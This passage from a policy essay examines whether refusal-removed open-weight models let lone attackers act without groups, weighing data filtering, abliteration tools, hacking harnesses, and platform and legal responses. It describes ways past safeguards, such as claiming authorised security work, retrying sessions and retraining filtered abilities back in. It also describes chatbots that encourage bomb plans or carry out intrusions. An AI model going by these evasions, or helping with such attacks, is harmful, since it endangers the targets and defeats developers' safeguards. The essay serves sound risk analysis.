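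One reason for the small effect is that Moonshot began filtering late, whereas O'Brien and colleagues started with an untrained model. The company's Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot removed security material from an intermediate stage of training and from the practice tasks that followed, so anything Kimi K3 had already learned about security remained.

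This can't be the whole explanation, because Kimi K3 solved only a third of the tasks. The rise from 33.3% to 81% happened after Moonshot had removed the security material. Some of the rise may come from documents the filter missed, and some from older knowledge that Kimi K3 had but could not yet use well. Much of it probably comes from ordinary programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does, try something, and learn from the error message. A programmer fixing bugs does nearly the same things. Casper and colleagues had asked whether a dangerous ability could emerge from harmless data that a filter lets through, and in hacking it apparently can.

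Moonshot also aimed only to keep K3.1 Pro behind the best closed models at attacks, not to make it bad at them. Reducing that ability further might have damaged the coding ability that makes the model attractive. K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on one test of coding agents.

A hazardous user could avoid even this small loss by choosing another model. Moonshot reports that an open-weight model from DeepSeek solved 85.7% of the same tasks. In both hacking and biology, filtering by one company therefore helps only as long as no other company publishes an equally capable unfiltered model.

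### What hobbyists want back

The case for filtering as a defence against lone users is that few harmless people want to undo it. Hobbyists who want refusals gone will keep finding and sharing ways round hardened refusals, but very few of them want a model to regain detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens. Lone users who want that knowledge back therefore can't rely on hobbyists to collect the missing material, retrain the model and check its answers. In the worked example, filtering moves a biological hazard from 20 hours of work, which one person can manage, towards an unmanageable 200 or 1,000.

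Hobbyists' complaints concern fiction, privacy, politics and needless lectures. A model that lacks information on enhancing a virus can still satisfy them on all of these. They would probably not notice that the information was missing, and so would not organise to restore it.

The weakness of filtering is that harmless users of open-weight models include doctors, vaccine researchers and biology teachers as well as hobbyists, and a filter broad enough to be durable will remove material these professionals need. Suppose a developer leaves out nearly all of virology. A university laboratory might then retrain the model on thousands of virology papers and publish the result for colleagues, as von Hippel would predict. A hazardous user could download that model and run a removal tool on it. The laboratory would have restored only the knowledge in its papers, perhaps without the most dangerous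 parts, but the hazardous user would have less left to restore.

Developers therefore face a trade-off in how broadly to filter training data. A narrow filter gives few harmless people a reason to undo it, but Casper and colleagues' survey suggests that narrow filters work less well than broad ones, which annoy more scientists. Maiwald and colleagues also found that training on permitted data alone can restore part of the ability a filter removed. Retraining a filtered protein model only on measurements from non-viral proteins closed between a third and two thirds of the gap in predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, depending on the test. Researchers could therefore restore some hazardous ability while working on something else.

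*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible solution, which is to train a model with extra modules that each specialise in one sensitive subject, such as virology, nuclear physics or cybersecurity. Taking out a module removes most of the model's ability in that subject and leaves its other abilities in place. A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and let approved laboratories use the full model on the developer's own computers. The laboratories would then have less reason to rebuild the missing knowledge in public. In the paper's experiments, retraining restored abilities less easily when a module had been taken out than when researchers had tried to erase the abilities from a finished model.

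Computer security is the hard case because people with harmless aims want almost everything that attackers want. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect their own software, including old, neglected systems. If Moonshot had cut the hacking score to 10%, penetration testers and software maintainers would have had good reasons to train the ability back in, as well as the skill, the lawful data and a quick way to check the results. At least one start-up already sells uncensored models for offensive security, and restoring a lost ability would be a natural next product. A lone attacker could therefore use a model that defenders had retrained just as easily as a novelist's uncensored model.

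Security filtering also has a bigger drawback for the developer. The K3.1 Pro result suggests that removing most of a model's hacking ability also makes it a worse programmer. A separate module would help only if the hacking ability stayed inside it. Data filtering is therefore a promising obstacle to people who use general-purpose refusal-removal tools for hazardous aims in biology, but only a slight one to those who use them for cyberattacks.

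### Ways round the missing knowledge

A user with hazardous aims might search the web for the knowledge that was filtered out of the model. The open-book test shows that a filtered model can use a passage that contains the answer, and many models can now search for passages themselves. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little in this case, because the person could have found the same information without it. This argument is persuasive for a single fact but less so for a long project. A beginner may find forty papers and understand none of them, while a good model could explain them in plain language, compare them and identify what is missing.

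But the test was easier than a real project. The researchers gave the model the right passage and designed the questions so that a non-expert could easily answer them with it. A user with hazardous aims has to know what to look for, recognise which sources are wrong and notice when a step is missing. A filtered model is little help with any of these because it lacks the background knowledge needed to assess the text. Some of the most dangerous details may not be on the public web.

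Someone with scientific training could supply much of that background. A virologist can read the papers directly, correct the model's mistakes, and use it for tasks that filtering doesn't affect, such as statistics or planning. Filtering would hardly slow a virologist down, but virologists already had most of the relevant knowledge before open-weight models existed. Filtering works best against people without that expertise.

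The most serious objection to data filtering is that one expert could undo it for everyone. That person might collect the missing material, retrain a strong model on it and publish the model. Others could then download it, as they now download uncensored models, without having to collect the material themselves. In this respect, data filtering is no safer than hardened refusals.

Hardened refusals and filtered training data differ in how many people might want to publish a way around them. Anyone who writes fiction, distrusts large companies or enjoys a technical challenge has a reason to publish a way around hardened refusals. Someone who publishes a model with restored knowledge of pathogens needs expertise in biology and in training models, money for data, and either a wish to cause harm or extreme carelessness about it. They would also have to repeat at least the retraining and testing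 whenever a better filtered model came out. Such people may exist, since Bostrom's reasoning about large populations applies to experts too, but they are far fewer than the hobbyists with a motive to defeat refusals.

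## What a lone user still lacks

The fourth premise of the argument about lone users is that a person with a capable, compliant model needs nothing else that only a group can provide. Besides software, groups have given their members practical skill, correction of mistakes, materials, money and encouragement. A model can replace some of these, and a lone person may already have others or be able to buy them. How much the person still lacks depends largely on whether the plan is carried out on computers or in a workshop or laboratory.

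### Skill that is hard to write down

Someone can read an accurate description of how to ride a bicycle and still fall off. Sociologists call the missing skill tacit knowledge. People acquire it by practising, preferably alongside someone who already has it, so it is hard to learn from a model's written answers.

Ingram reports in *The handler was the app* that Antonia Juelich, for a Cambridge study of jihadist groups in Nigeria, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province. Fighters from the rival group wanted to jump over trenches on motorcycles, as they had seen in a film, and an AI chatbot gave a commander the steps. Mechanics then tuned the motorcycles, and the riders dug practice trenches and jumped until they stopped falling in. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist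 groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*.

The chatbot contributed instructions, while the group provided mechanics, a training ground and 26 riders, 18 of whom died. If all 26 kept trying until they either succeeded or died, a lone rider with the same instructions would have had less than one chance in three of succeeding. Former fighters may misremember, and stories like this can become exaggerated as they are retold. But ADF Magazine reports that Juelich also found that these groups organise their use of AI through specialised units and internal training. A compliant model is therefore useful to groups as well as to people who want to act alone, and a group can get more out of it.

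Attacks on computers consist of commands and code, so a model that can describe a step can often carry it out too. To do so, it needs a harness, a program that lets it run commands, keeps track of what it has done and prompts it to continue when needed. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina that a CrowdStrike analyst had studied. The attacker chose the target and asked the model to find a way in, without telling it where to look or how. Within 90 minutes the model had found and exploited a flaw of a well-known type. The attacker may have been several people, but nothing in the account required more than one.

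Laboratory work is at the other extreme. Novices with language models finished a sequence of laboratory tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. Even well-supplied groups have failed. Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, but the anthrax bacteria it released in Tokyo in 1993 harmed nobody.

The FBI concluded that one man sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Its suspect had worked on anthrax for years at an army laboratory, which gave him equipment, experienced colleagues and the bacteria themselves. A scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, an expert can act without a dedicated community. But this expert got his skill and materials from a legitimate institution, and a beginner with a model lacks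 both.

### Finding out what went wrong

In a group, a more experienced member can check someone's work before anyone relies on it. A lone user attacking computers can get much of this correction from the target, since each attempt either works or fails. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has studied the harnesses attackers now use, which search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. Their constant attempts also leave traces that defenders can easily detect, so learning by failure increases the risk of getting caught.

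A model can also replace some of the people in a group. ISACA's *AI-driven ransomware fuels rise in new cyberthreat groups* describes a Chinese-backed group that had Anthropic's Claude carry out 80 to 90% of each operation, with human operators intervening at only four to six decision points per intrusion. If a lone user could divide the work the same way, the invented project's 200 hours of hazard-specific work would take 20 to 40 hours of the user's own time. One person had 35 hours left after learning the removal tool, so the project would move from far out of reach to borderline. But the operators in the real case had state backing and probably knew what to do at each decision point, which a beginner may not.

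The need for such decisions is probably shrinking. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models have solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built, in which the testers had planted no flaw for the models to find. But this is a test result, and a lone user can't benefit until a model that capable is available without strong safeguards.

With physical devices, mistakes can stay hidden until it is too late to correct them. In 2026 the US Justice Department announced an indictment accusing a Missouri man of illegally manufacturing explosives. It also links his instructional videos to the attacker who killed 14 people with a truck in New Orleans on 1 January 2025. According to the indictment, the attacker had built devices consistent with the videos, but the ones he placed did not detonate. The announcement also describes a May 2026 explosion at a private home,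 whose occupant told investigators that he had made devices after watching online tutorials. These are allegations, but they fit the view that a person can follow public instructions and still make a device that fails or explodes at home.

A model might have done better than a video, because it can answer questions and analyse a photograph. But it can use only what the user shows or tells it, and a beginner may leave out the detail that matters. Testing a bomb is also dangerous and loud. With a pathogen, some mistakes can't be detected without specialised equipment, and testing whether it spreads among people would itself be an attack.

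Checking written advice about biology takes expertise too. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) discusses tests by the *New York Times* in which public chatbots gave biosecurity experts very detailed suggestions about acquiring and using dangerous agents. A beginner could not judge, as the experts could, which suggestions were sound.

### Materials and money

Someone who attacks computers needs little besides a computer, an internet connection and some money for computing time. Turning a break-in into income is harder. In the ransomware trade, some criminals sell access to networks, others negotiate with victims, and others launder the payments. A model can write the messages to the victim, but it can't supply a money launderer the attacker can trust. A lone extortionist may still depend on a criminal business, even if they broke in without help. Someone who only wants to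 destroy data or shut down a service doesn't have this problem.

A model can tell someone planning a physical attack what to buy, but that person still has to obtain it. US prosecutors said that a man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had looked up explosives with an AI chat application. They also accused a second man, who shared his extreme views, of sending him about 180 pounds of a chemical used in explosives. The bomber was alone at the scene and may have used a chatbot in place of a teacher, but he apparently had help getting some of his materials.

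A lone user with biological aims would also need materials, equipment and laboratory space. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens restrict access to them, and many companies that make DNA to order check what customers request. A working scientist may already have access to some of what is needed. Other people would have to deceive a supplier, steal the materials or make them, which would require practical skill they lack. Equipment and laboratory space cost much more than running a language model, and every purchase or rental creates another record. A model could reduce the money wasted on mistakes, but only if its advice were correct and the user could follow it.

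### Encouragement

Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher at NCITE, told NPR that some abliterated models respond to a bomb plan with bubbly enthusiasm, and that this worries him more than the instructions they give. He imagines a model gradually drawing someone without other social ties down a darker path.

Removing a model's refusals while leaving its friendliness could plausibly lead it to praise a plan that it would otherwise have rejected. The model is available at any hour and can keep discussing the plan for as long as the user wants. In a real group, a member may get frightened, argue against the plan or inform the police. A model on a private computer normally has no way of alerting anyone, and refusal removal makes it less likely to object.

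In the invented example, each hazardous user gives up after 40 hours, 5 of which go to learning the tool. If a model's encouragement kept one of them going for 80 hours, that person would have 75 hours for the hazard-specific work instead of 35. Encouragement could therefore make a difference even if the model taught the user nothing new. It would probably matter most in long, discouraging projects, such as laboratory work, and less to a thief who hopes to get paid within a week. Persistence doesn't make up for missing skill or materials, however.

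Hunter was describing demonstrations he had seen and his fears, not measuring an effect. One court case comes closer to showing one. In December 2021 a young man acting alone entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot, which had encouraged him. In 2023 a British court sentenced him to nine years. But he had also been psychotic, so we can't tell from the messages how far the chatbot influenced his decision, and the chatbot was a commercial product, not an uncensored model.

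Other evidence is weaker than its publicity suggests. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, talked to a Character.ai chatbot that its creator had presented as a senior ISIS commander, and it tried to recruit him. An article from the research network GNET questions how much such experiments prove. Hall had gone looking for an extremist chatbot, and it behaved as its creator had described. The exchange doesn't show that an ordinary model would radicalise someone who came to it with a grievance.

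Long before chatbots, lone attackers could also get encouragement from groups without joining them. A Counter Extremism Project bulletin describes a poster calling for lone attacks, from a propaganda outlet linked to ISIS's Afghan branch, and a TikTok account that advocated attacks and offered an archive of manuals. Six of the account's videos averaged 339 views. Unlike such material, a model can respond to one person's doubts and circumstances. But propaganda gives people a cause and the promise of admiration from others who share it, which a private chatbot can only imitate.

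ISD's *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), a study of chatbots and AI companions, recommends that companies test longer and escalating conversations and find ways to intervene beyond refusing requests or closing accounts. The developer of an open-weight model can test it before release, but nobody can intervene in a conversation on a user's own machine.

### Recorded use by extremists

The most widely reported claim about extremists and uncensored AI comes from the person in the pro-ISIS chat room. The Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online*, the original account, gives several reasons to treat the claim as weak evidence. The person posted what appeared to be a conversation with an online service called Uncensored AI and acknowledged in the post that part of the plan was impossible. They also claimed that a paid version would explain how to make any explosive. In January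 2026, the project's researchers asked the free version for step-by-step instructions and did not get them, but they did not report testing the paid version.

The person shared the conversation with a room of like-minded people, so this would not be an example of someone acting alone even if the answers had been useful.

The evidence that attackers use AI of some kind is stronger. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) opens with the arrest of a teenager in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that he may have used AI in the plot. McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026) cites research by Tech Against Terrorism which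 found that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell in India used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025.

The Delhi plotters were a group and used a mainstream service, so the case isn't evidence that removal tools matter or that a lone user can do without a group. Extremists may often manage without an uncensored model. Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models on terrorism-related requests, and according to ICCT, a third of them gave answers that the testers considered helpful to terrorists. No public court case appears to show that an attacker got help from a downloaded uncensored model.

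Extremist groups also teach their supporters to use AI. GNET describes a 2023 guide from a media outlet that supports Islamic State on how to use AI tools while protecting one's privacy. It also describes a supporter who used an open-source tool to spread translated propaganda. That supporter benefited from a general-purpose tool that others had built, but used it to serve a movement, and translating a text is far easier than carrying out an attack.

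### Recorded use by criminals

The recommendation of Heretic to a user on a cybercrime forum is minor evidence. Nobody has reported whether the user followed it or made any scam calls with the resulting model. The user had also turned to a forum for help, so the case shows one community directing people to another community's tool.

Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 forum listings, mainly by searching for the names of uncensored models, and found 32 that were relevant. Of these, 20 advertised applications, and only the other 12 contained the instructions for newcomers. The small number of relevant listings suggests that these models were not a leading topic on the forums at the time. But forum members had little need to discuss a model they could download, and newer models are much more capable.

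The best evidence of actual attacks comes from the NCSC. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026) write that since September 2026, organisations in several sectors have reported attacks by people using harnesses that security testers had designed for defence. The attackers combine these harnesses with cheap, capable open models or with closed models accessed through illegal resellers. Johnson reports that the effects ranged from outages to full control of a victim's systems.

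The NCSC handles incidents itself, so its account is much better evidence than a boast in a chat room. It shows attackers succeeding with general-purpose models. But the agency published no count and did not say how many attackers worked alone or used models without refusals. CrowdStrike says it is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI. Its analyst also said that the safeguards of older open models are easy to overcome, and that starting a new session and trying again was often enough. Many of these attackers would therefore have found a removal tool convenient but not necessary.

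The NCSC also found that the attackers exploited only known kinds of weakness and that the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacks. The attackers gained speed, persistence and lower costs. Those gains could still matter a great deal to a lone user, because a group's main advantage in such work is often having more people to try things. One person who leaves a model running overnight can make far more attempts than a small team typing by hand.

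Some earlier assessments were more cautious. In June 2026, a security consultant told Axios (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*) that much of the AI-written attack code found in real use was not very good, and that criminals did not yet have the skill to use AI at the scale they wanted. In its forecast to 2027, the NCSC expected only highly capable states to have the money, data and expertise for the most advanced uses of AI, and other attackers to repurpose existing models. The autumn attacks fit that forecast fairly well, because they were numerous and fast but not technically new.

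### What the scarcity of cases can show

When someone runs a model on a private computer, investigators can find the conversation only if they seize the machine and can read its contents. Even then, prosecutors need not mention the model if other evidence is enough to convict. Companies that run closed models can search their records and give them to the police. Known cases therefore probably overrepresent services such as ChatGPT, even if attackers use uncensored models just as often.

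When police uncover a plot in which the attacker used an uncensored model, nobody knows how often that fact becomes public. What the absence of known cases implies depends heavily on that rate. If the rate were one in ten, for example, the chance of no public case would be 35% after ten such plots and about half a percent after 50, so the absence of cases would be compatible with several plots but not with hundreds. If the rate were one in a hundred, 50 plots would leave no public case about 60% of the time.

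The calculation also leaves out everyone the police have not caught, including people who asked questions and gave up and people who are still preparing. Court cases also lag behind events, and Heretic has existed for only about a year, less time than many terrorism prosecutions take.

If uncensored models had already enabled many lone people to cause mass casualties, we would know about the attacks, even if we did not know the models' role. The lack of such attacks is fairly good evidence that premises 3 and 4 have rarely both held so far for the most destructive plans. It is weaker evidence about the future, especially in computer security. In September 2026, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record rate at which companies were fixing flaws. In November, the NCSC reported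 a marked rise that had begun in September.

People can also wrongly assume that a new tool must change terrorism because extremists have shown interest in it. Broekaret and Clarke criticise this technological determinism in an article about Islamic State and AI. Direct evidence about lone users of uncensored models is scarce, so technologies with longer public records offer a useful comparison.

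### Security-testing tools

Many security professionals publish their testing tools for free, as Metasploit's developers did in 2003, and criminals and governments also use these tools. In 2020, the security company Recorded Future identified more than 10,000 servers as controlling malicious software and found Metasploit on about a tenth of them, although some of these may have belonged to legitimate testers.

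The attacks the NCSC reported continue the pattern with AI. The agency named six published harnesses. According to Martin, one of them was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October 2026, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-backed groups use it. The attackers did not need to build the harness or train the model.

This is the closest match to the argument about lone users, since people with legitimate aims maintain a tool and attackers take it. But dedicated criminal groups continued to operate. They used the free tools to save on development and still divided up the remaining work, such as choosing victims and collecting money. This resembles the middle case of the invented example, in which a free tool helps small groups more than it helps individuals.

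The comparison fails in one important respect, because a testing tool contains methods of attack, whereas a refusal-removal tool contains none and depends entirely on what the model can do. Defenders can also study a published attack tool and learn to recognise its traffic on their networks. They can't detect that somebody has removed a model's refusals until that person uses the model against them, and even then the traces come from the attack rather than the removal.

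### Printed guns

Hobbyists who publish designs for 3D-printed guns often do so because they oppose gun laws or enjoy the engineering. They have formed online communities to test and improve the designs. Police in 20 US cities recovered just over 30 printed guns in 2020 and about 325 in 2024, according to figures collected by the campaign group Everytown. Most of the people who had them were presumably ordinary criminals or enthusiasts, not terrorists.

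Some attackers have reused hobbyists' work. In October 2019 a man with no known accomplices attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, with home-made guns, some of which had printed parts. Published designs had helped him obtain guns without a smuggler or a terrorist group, though they hadn't given him a gunsmith's skill. His guns jammed repeatedly and he failed to get through the synagogue's door, but he killed two people nearby.

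An American case points the other way. 3D Printing Industry's *Tulsa man charged with attempting to supply 3D printed weapons* describes a former Army National Guard member who allegedly tried to supply printed weapons to an undercover agent he believed had ties to al-Qaeda. Investigators say he had also urged an online group to develop combat and computer skills and offered it more than 500 pages of notes and army manuals. The Justice Department (2025) emphasises that these are allegations. If they are true, he wanted to strengthen a group, and printing was a way to do so.

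The community that formed around printed guns was interested in guns rather than terrorism, but its members did the testing that a lone attacker would otherwise have had to do. No comparable public community tests methods for making pathogens. A finished gun is also already a weapon, while a language model's answer is only a start. Guns are more like software than biology in that a maker can find out whether one works by firing it, though the Halle attacker's guns still failed.

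### Add-ons for image models

Image models are an example of a general-purpose tool that wasn't enough for some users. In 2022 developers began to publish open image models that could produce pictures of almost any scene, including sexual ones once users had switched off a filter. But a model can't depict a person who wasn't in its training data, so people who wanted fake sexual images of a classmate or a minor celebrity made add-ons, small files that let a model reproduce one person's appearance.

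Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford counted nearly 35,000 downloadable add-ons and other model variants of this kind in 2025. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% depicted women, and the subjects ranged from global celebrities to people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. A user could make one from as few as 20 photographs in as little as 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

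Companies had built the general models for artists, designers and hobbyists. People who reused them for deepfakes would not have got far with the models alone, but they formed large communities that shared add-ons for depicting specific people, along with advice on how to make them. Somebody who wanted images of a celebrity could then download a finished add-on and act alone, while anyone targeting a private individual had to make a new one but could follow other people's instructions.

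This suggests that a free general tool does not always make a dedicated community unnecessary. When the tool lacks something that many people want, they may form a community to supply it. This was easy for deepfakes because the missing information was in ordinary photographs, the work was cheap, and anyone could tell at a glance whether the result looked right. Thousands of people also wanted the results, and many of them did not regard making them as a serious crime.

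Unlike missing knowledge about hacking, which has most of these features, missing knowledge about pathogens has almost none, so a public community of the same kind is unlikely to form around it.

Add-ons have also become less necessary, despite the demand for them. Newer image models can copy a face from one or two photographs supplied with the request, so a general model now does much of what once required specialised training. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai similarly trained it to find computer security flaws. A general-purpose model may be able to do work that required a dedicated community a year earlier.

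## What the argument means for rules and safeguards

If a person with hazardous aims needs no dedicated community, watching for such communities gives the police little warning, and banning them removes little of the risk. Groups risk exposure because any member may talk too freely, lose their nerve or turn informant. If the police have an independent 5% chance of noticing each person in a plot, they have about a 40% chance of noticing at least one member of a group of ten, but only a 5% chance of noticing someone who works alone.

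Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a young man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Researchers at OALABS identified him from files on a hijacked server. Nothing in Uren's account suggests that he belonged to a group. He didn't need a refusal-removal tool. He told the models that he was doing authorised security work, and together they flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions.

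People get abliterated models openly from Hugging Face and GitHub, as NPR points out. But after members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of these models in April 2026, one of them, Andy Ogles, said the software was available on "kind of the black market". The police could watch the hobbyists on Hugging Face and GitHub, but they would learn very little. At Bostrom's rate of one dangerous person in a million, the thousand or so people who make uncensored models would almost certainly include none. At a hundred times that rate, the chance of finding one among them would still be only about one in ten.

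The older approach is still useful where a plan needs more than software. Someone who wants to make a pathogen still needs skill and materials that usually come from other people, although free tools can make small groups more effective. But for attacks on computers, rules and safeguards have to act on something a lone user depends on, such as the site that hosts the model, the tool, the model itself or the target's weaknesses.

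### Hosting platforms

Hugging Face forbids "content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", as well as content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, which quotes the policy. Whether this covers an uncensored model depends largely on the word "designed", because the model will write malicious code if asked, but whoever removed its refusals may have designed it for fiction.

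The policy seems to depend heavily on what the uploader writes. The model that Hugging Face took down in October 2026 had its offensive purpose in its name. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another abliterated version of the same original model, GLM-5.3, to anyone who accepted some conditions. Hugging Face did not answer his questions about why it had removed one model and left others. If the name made the difference, an uploader can comply by choosing one that doesn't mention the model's purpose. The removal may still have kept a few beginners from finding a model advertised as suitable for attacks, and it barely affected harmless users.

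A ban on all uncensored models would do more. The best argument for one draws on Alan Woodward's distinction between a criminal who removes a model's refusals in private and a site that offers such models to everybody. In the invented example, losing the ready-made tools would stop a person who cannot program but barely delay a programmer, so mass distribution matters mainly to beginners.

That reasoning holds only if the beginner can't find a copy elsewhere. 10a Labs argues that taking down an original removes its author from the site but leaves the model in circulation, because other accounts and sites already hold repackaged copies. A takedown can even give people who might otherwise have downloaded a file and left a reason to organise. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after Civitai, a site for image models, banned models of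 real people under pressure from payment companies, users gathered on the chat service Discord to save the files. Hundreds of members were soon finding removed models and uploading them to Hugging Face, and some shared a program that moved them in batches.

10a Labs suggests that acting on the three accounts that made 52% of the copies would affect more of the supply than acting on the many people who make originals. But a hazardous user needs only one copy. If those accounts had chosen models at random, closing them would remove both copies of an original that had two about 27% of the time, and the original would still be there. Closing the accounts would also hurt people who want ordinary models in a convenient format, since one of the three converts thousands of those. A platform could avoid that harm by removing only the uncensored files, but it would have to identify them.

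Milder measures may offer a better trade-off. Hugging Face lists several that it considers for a model that users flag as high-risk, including showing it less prominently, asking the uploader to make it private, and requiring visitors to request access. The 10a Labs survey offers some evidence that prominence matters. Nearly a third of the applications ran on one family of models, mainly because a popular catalogue offered it by default. If the catalogue's owner changed the default, a novelist could still look up an uncensored model by name, but an attacker could too, so the change would hinder only people who are careless or barely interested.

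Uren's account of police action against cybercrime is mildly encouraging about friction of this kind. Operation Endgame, an international campaign against criminal services, disrupted a malware delivery tool called Bumblebee in May 2024, but it was back by October. Two others returned, one within three months and the other within six. Still, the disruptions forced criminals to spend time rebuilding their methods, and some sellers became warier about whom they dealt with. Uren compares the work to mowing a lawn. Uncensored models are harder to disrupt than those services, which relied on servers that the police could seize, because a downloaded model keeps working after the site that supplied it disappears.

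Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's complaint that a few companies decide what is acceptable applies to platforms as much as to laboratories. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face strengthens it, because a broad ban would leave a chip company deciding which models people may share. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports the opposite view from Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, who thinks that the possible benefits of these models do not outweigh the risks and that whoever releases one loses control of it. Her second point is correct, but it also limits what a platform can achieve, since a platform cannot control files that people have already downloaded. Woodward himself accepts that security professionals find unrestricted models useful for investigating flaws.

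### Rules about a tool's purpose

In 2025 the British government proposed a new offence in its Crime and Policing Bill, covering anyone who makes, possesses or supplies an AI tool made or adapted for producing child sexual abuse images. Few people would defend such a tool, and harmless users such as novelists don't need one, so the rule burdens them little. The rule also suits these tools because making one requires training a model on particular material, which is work specific to that hazard and leaves evidence of what the maker wanted.

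GitHub has a similar rule for software. Its *Synthetic Media and AI Tools* policy bans projects that are designed for, promote or suggest using AI to make child abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub looks at each project in context, including how its developers configured and marketed it. GitHub's *Active Malware or Exploits* describes a lighter approach to attack software that defenders also use. GitHub rarely restricts such projects. When it does, it usually puts the files behind a login, keeps the restriction temporary where it can, and lets the owner appeal.

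Purpose-based rules don't catch attackers who rely on general-purpose tools, because the person who makes the tool and the person who misuses it have different purposes. Heretic's developer made it to remove refusals in general, and the novelist uses it to write a kidnapper's telephone call. Neither breaks a purpose-based rule. When a stranger downloads the novelist's modified model to attack a hospital, only the stranger has a hazardous purpose, and the law against attacking hospitals already covers that case. A purpose-based rule works well against a dedicated community, whose members do make things for a hazardous purpose, but according to the argument about lone users, some attackers no longer need such a community.

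A law could instead depend on what the maker expects to happen. Britain's Computer Misuse Act already makes it an offence to supply a tool in the belief that someone is likely to use it for a computer crime. The chance that any one download of a refusal-removal tool leads to a crime is tiny, but across a million downloads some crime is close to certain. A rule that applied "likely" to each copy would again fail to cover the help the tool gives the rare user with hazardous aims, while a rule that applied it to all copies together would also cover the security-testing tool Metasploit, and probably the web browser.

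Hugging Face has one rule that depends on what a file could do. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, uploaders must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. One of the tracker's headings links the duty to Australian users, so it may not bind everyone. A strict reading would rule out many uncensored models, since a model that refuses nothing will presumably write propaganda too. It would also create problems for makers of ordinary base models, which were not trained to refuse. The duty does not mention cyberattacks or pathogens.

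The most direct option is to ban the removal of refusals for any reason. There is a precedent in American copyright law, which since 1998 has forbidden people to supply tools designed mainly to break copy protection, even to customers who only want to watch a film they have bought. In 1999 programmers published DeCSS, a short program that unlocked DVDs. A court ordered a website to take it down, and protesters copied it widely, including on T-shirts. The ban still kept such tools out of ordinary shops and mainstream products, which probably discouraged people who would not go looking for them.

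A ban on refusal removal would probably have a similar effect, stopping mainly unskilled users. It would burden novelists, people who want private answers, and researchers such as Andy Arditi's team, who would need an exemption. The ban would also be hard to define. Qi and colleagues found that retraining a model on harmless material weakens its refusals, so a hobbyist who trained a model to write sonnets might break the law by accident.

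Arditi, who has mixed feelings about abliteration because he helped make it possible, would prefer something between models that developers control completely and models with almost no safeguards. 何 reports that he wants research into ways to customise a model without removing all of its safeguards. If that worked, the novelist could allow violent fiction and keep the refusals about pathogens. Fewer people would then have a reason to maintain tools that remove everything, and a ban on those tools would have much smaller drawbacks. The obstacle is as much technical as political. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, refusals of harmful content fell sharply across subjects, so developers would probably have to train models differently from the start to make selective removal possible. Selective removal also wouldn't satisfy Weidmann, who objects to a company choosing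 which refusals users can turn off.

### What developers can do before release

A developer that expects hobbyists to remove a model's refusals can remove them first and see what the model will do. OpenAI did this and more with GPT-OSS. Such a test stops nobody by itself, but it helps the company decide whether to publish the weights, filter the training data or wait. Harmless users lose nothing unless the company withholds the model because of the result. The main weakness is that the result goes out of date, since a better harness may let the same weights do more a year later, when the company can no longer withdraw them.

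Data filtering goes further because it reduces what an uncensored copy knows, at least in biology. A strict filter also removes knowledge that doctors and vaccine researchers use, and one company's filter gives no protection if a rival publishes an equally capable model without one.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. Axios reports that the company used the time to strengthen the model's safeguards and give selected security partners access in controlled environments. The benefits of partner access last much longer. Hobbyists can strip out safeguards, and before the end of August a California start-up was selling a version of GLM-5.3 without refusals. But a flaw that a partner found and repaired during those two weeks stays repaired, whatever anyone later does to the model.

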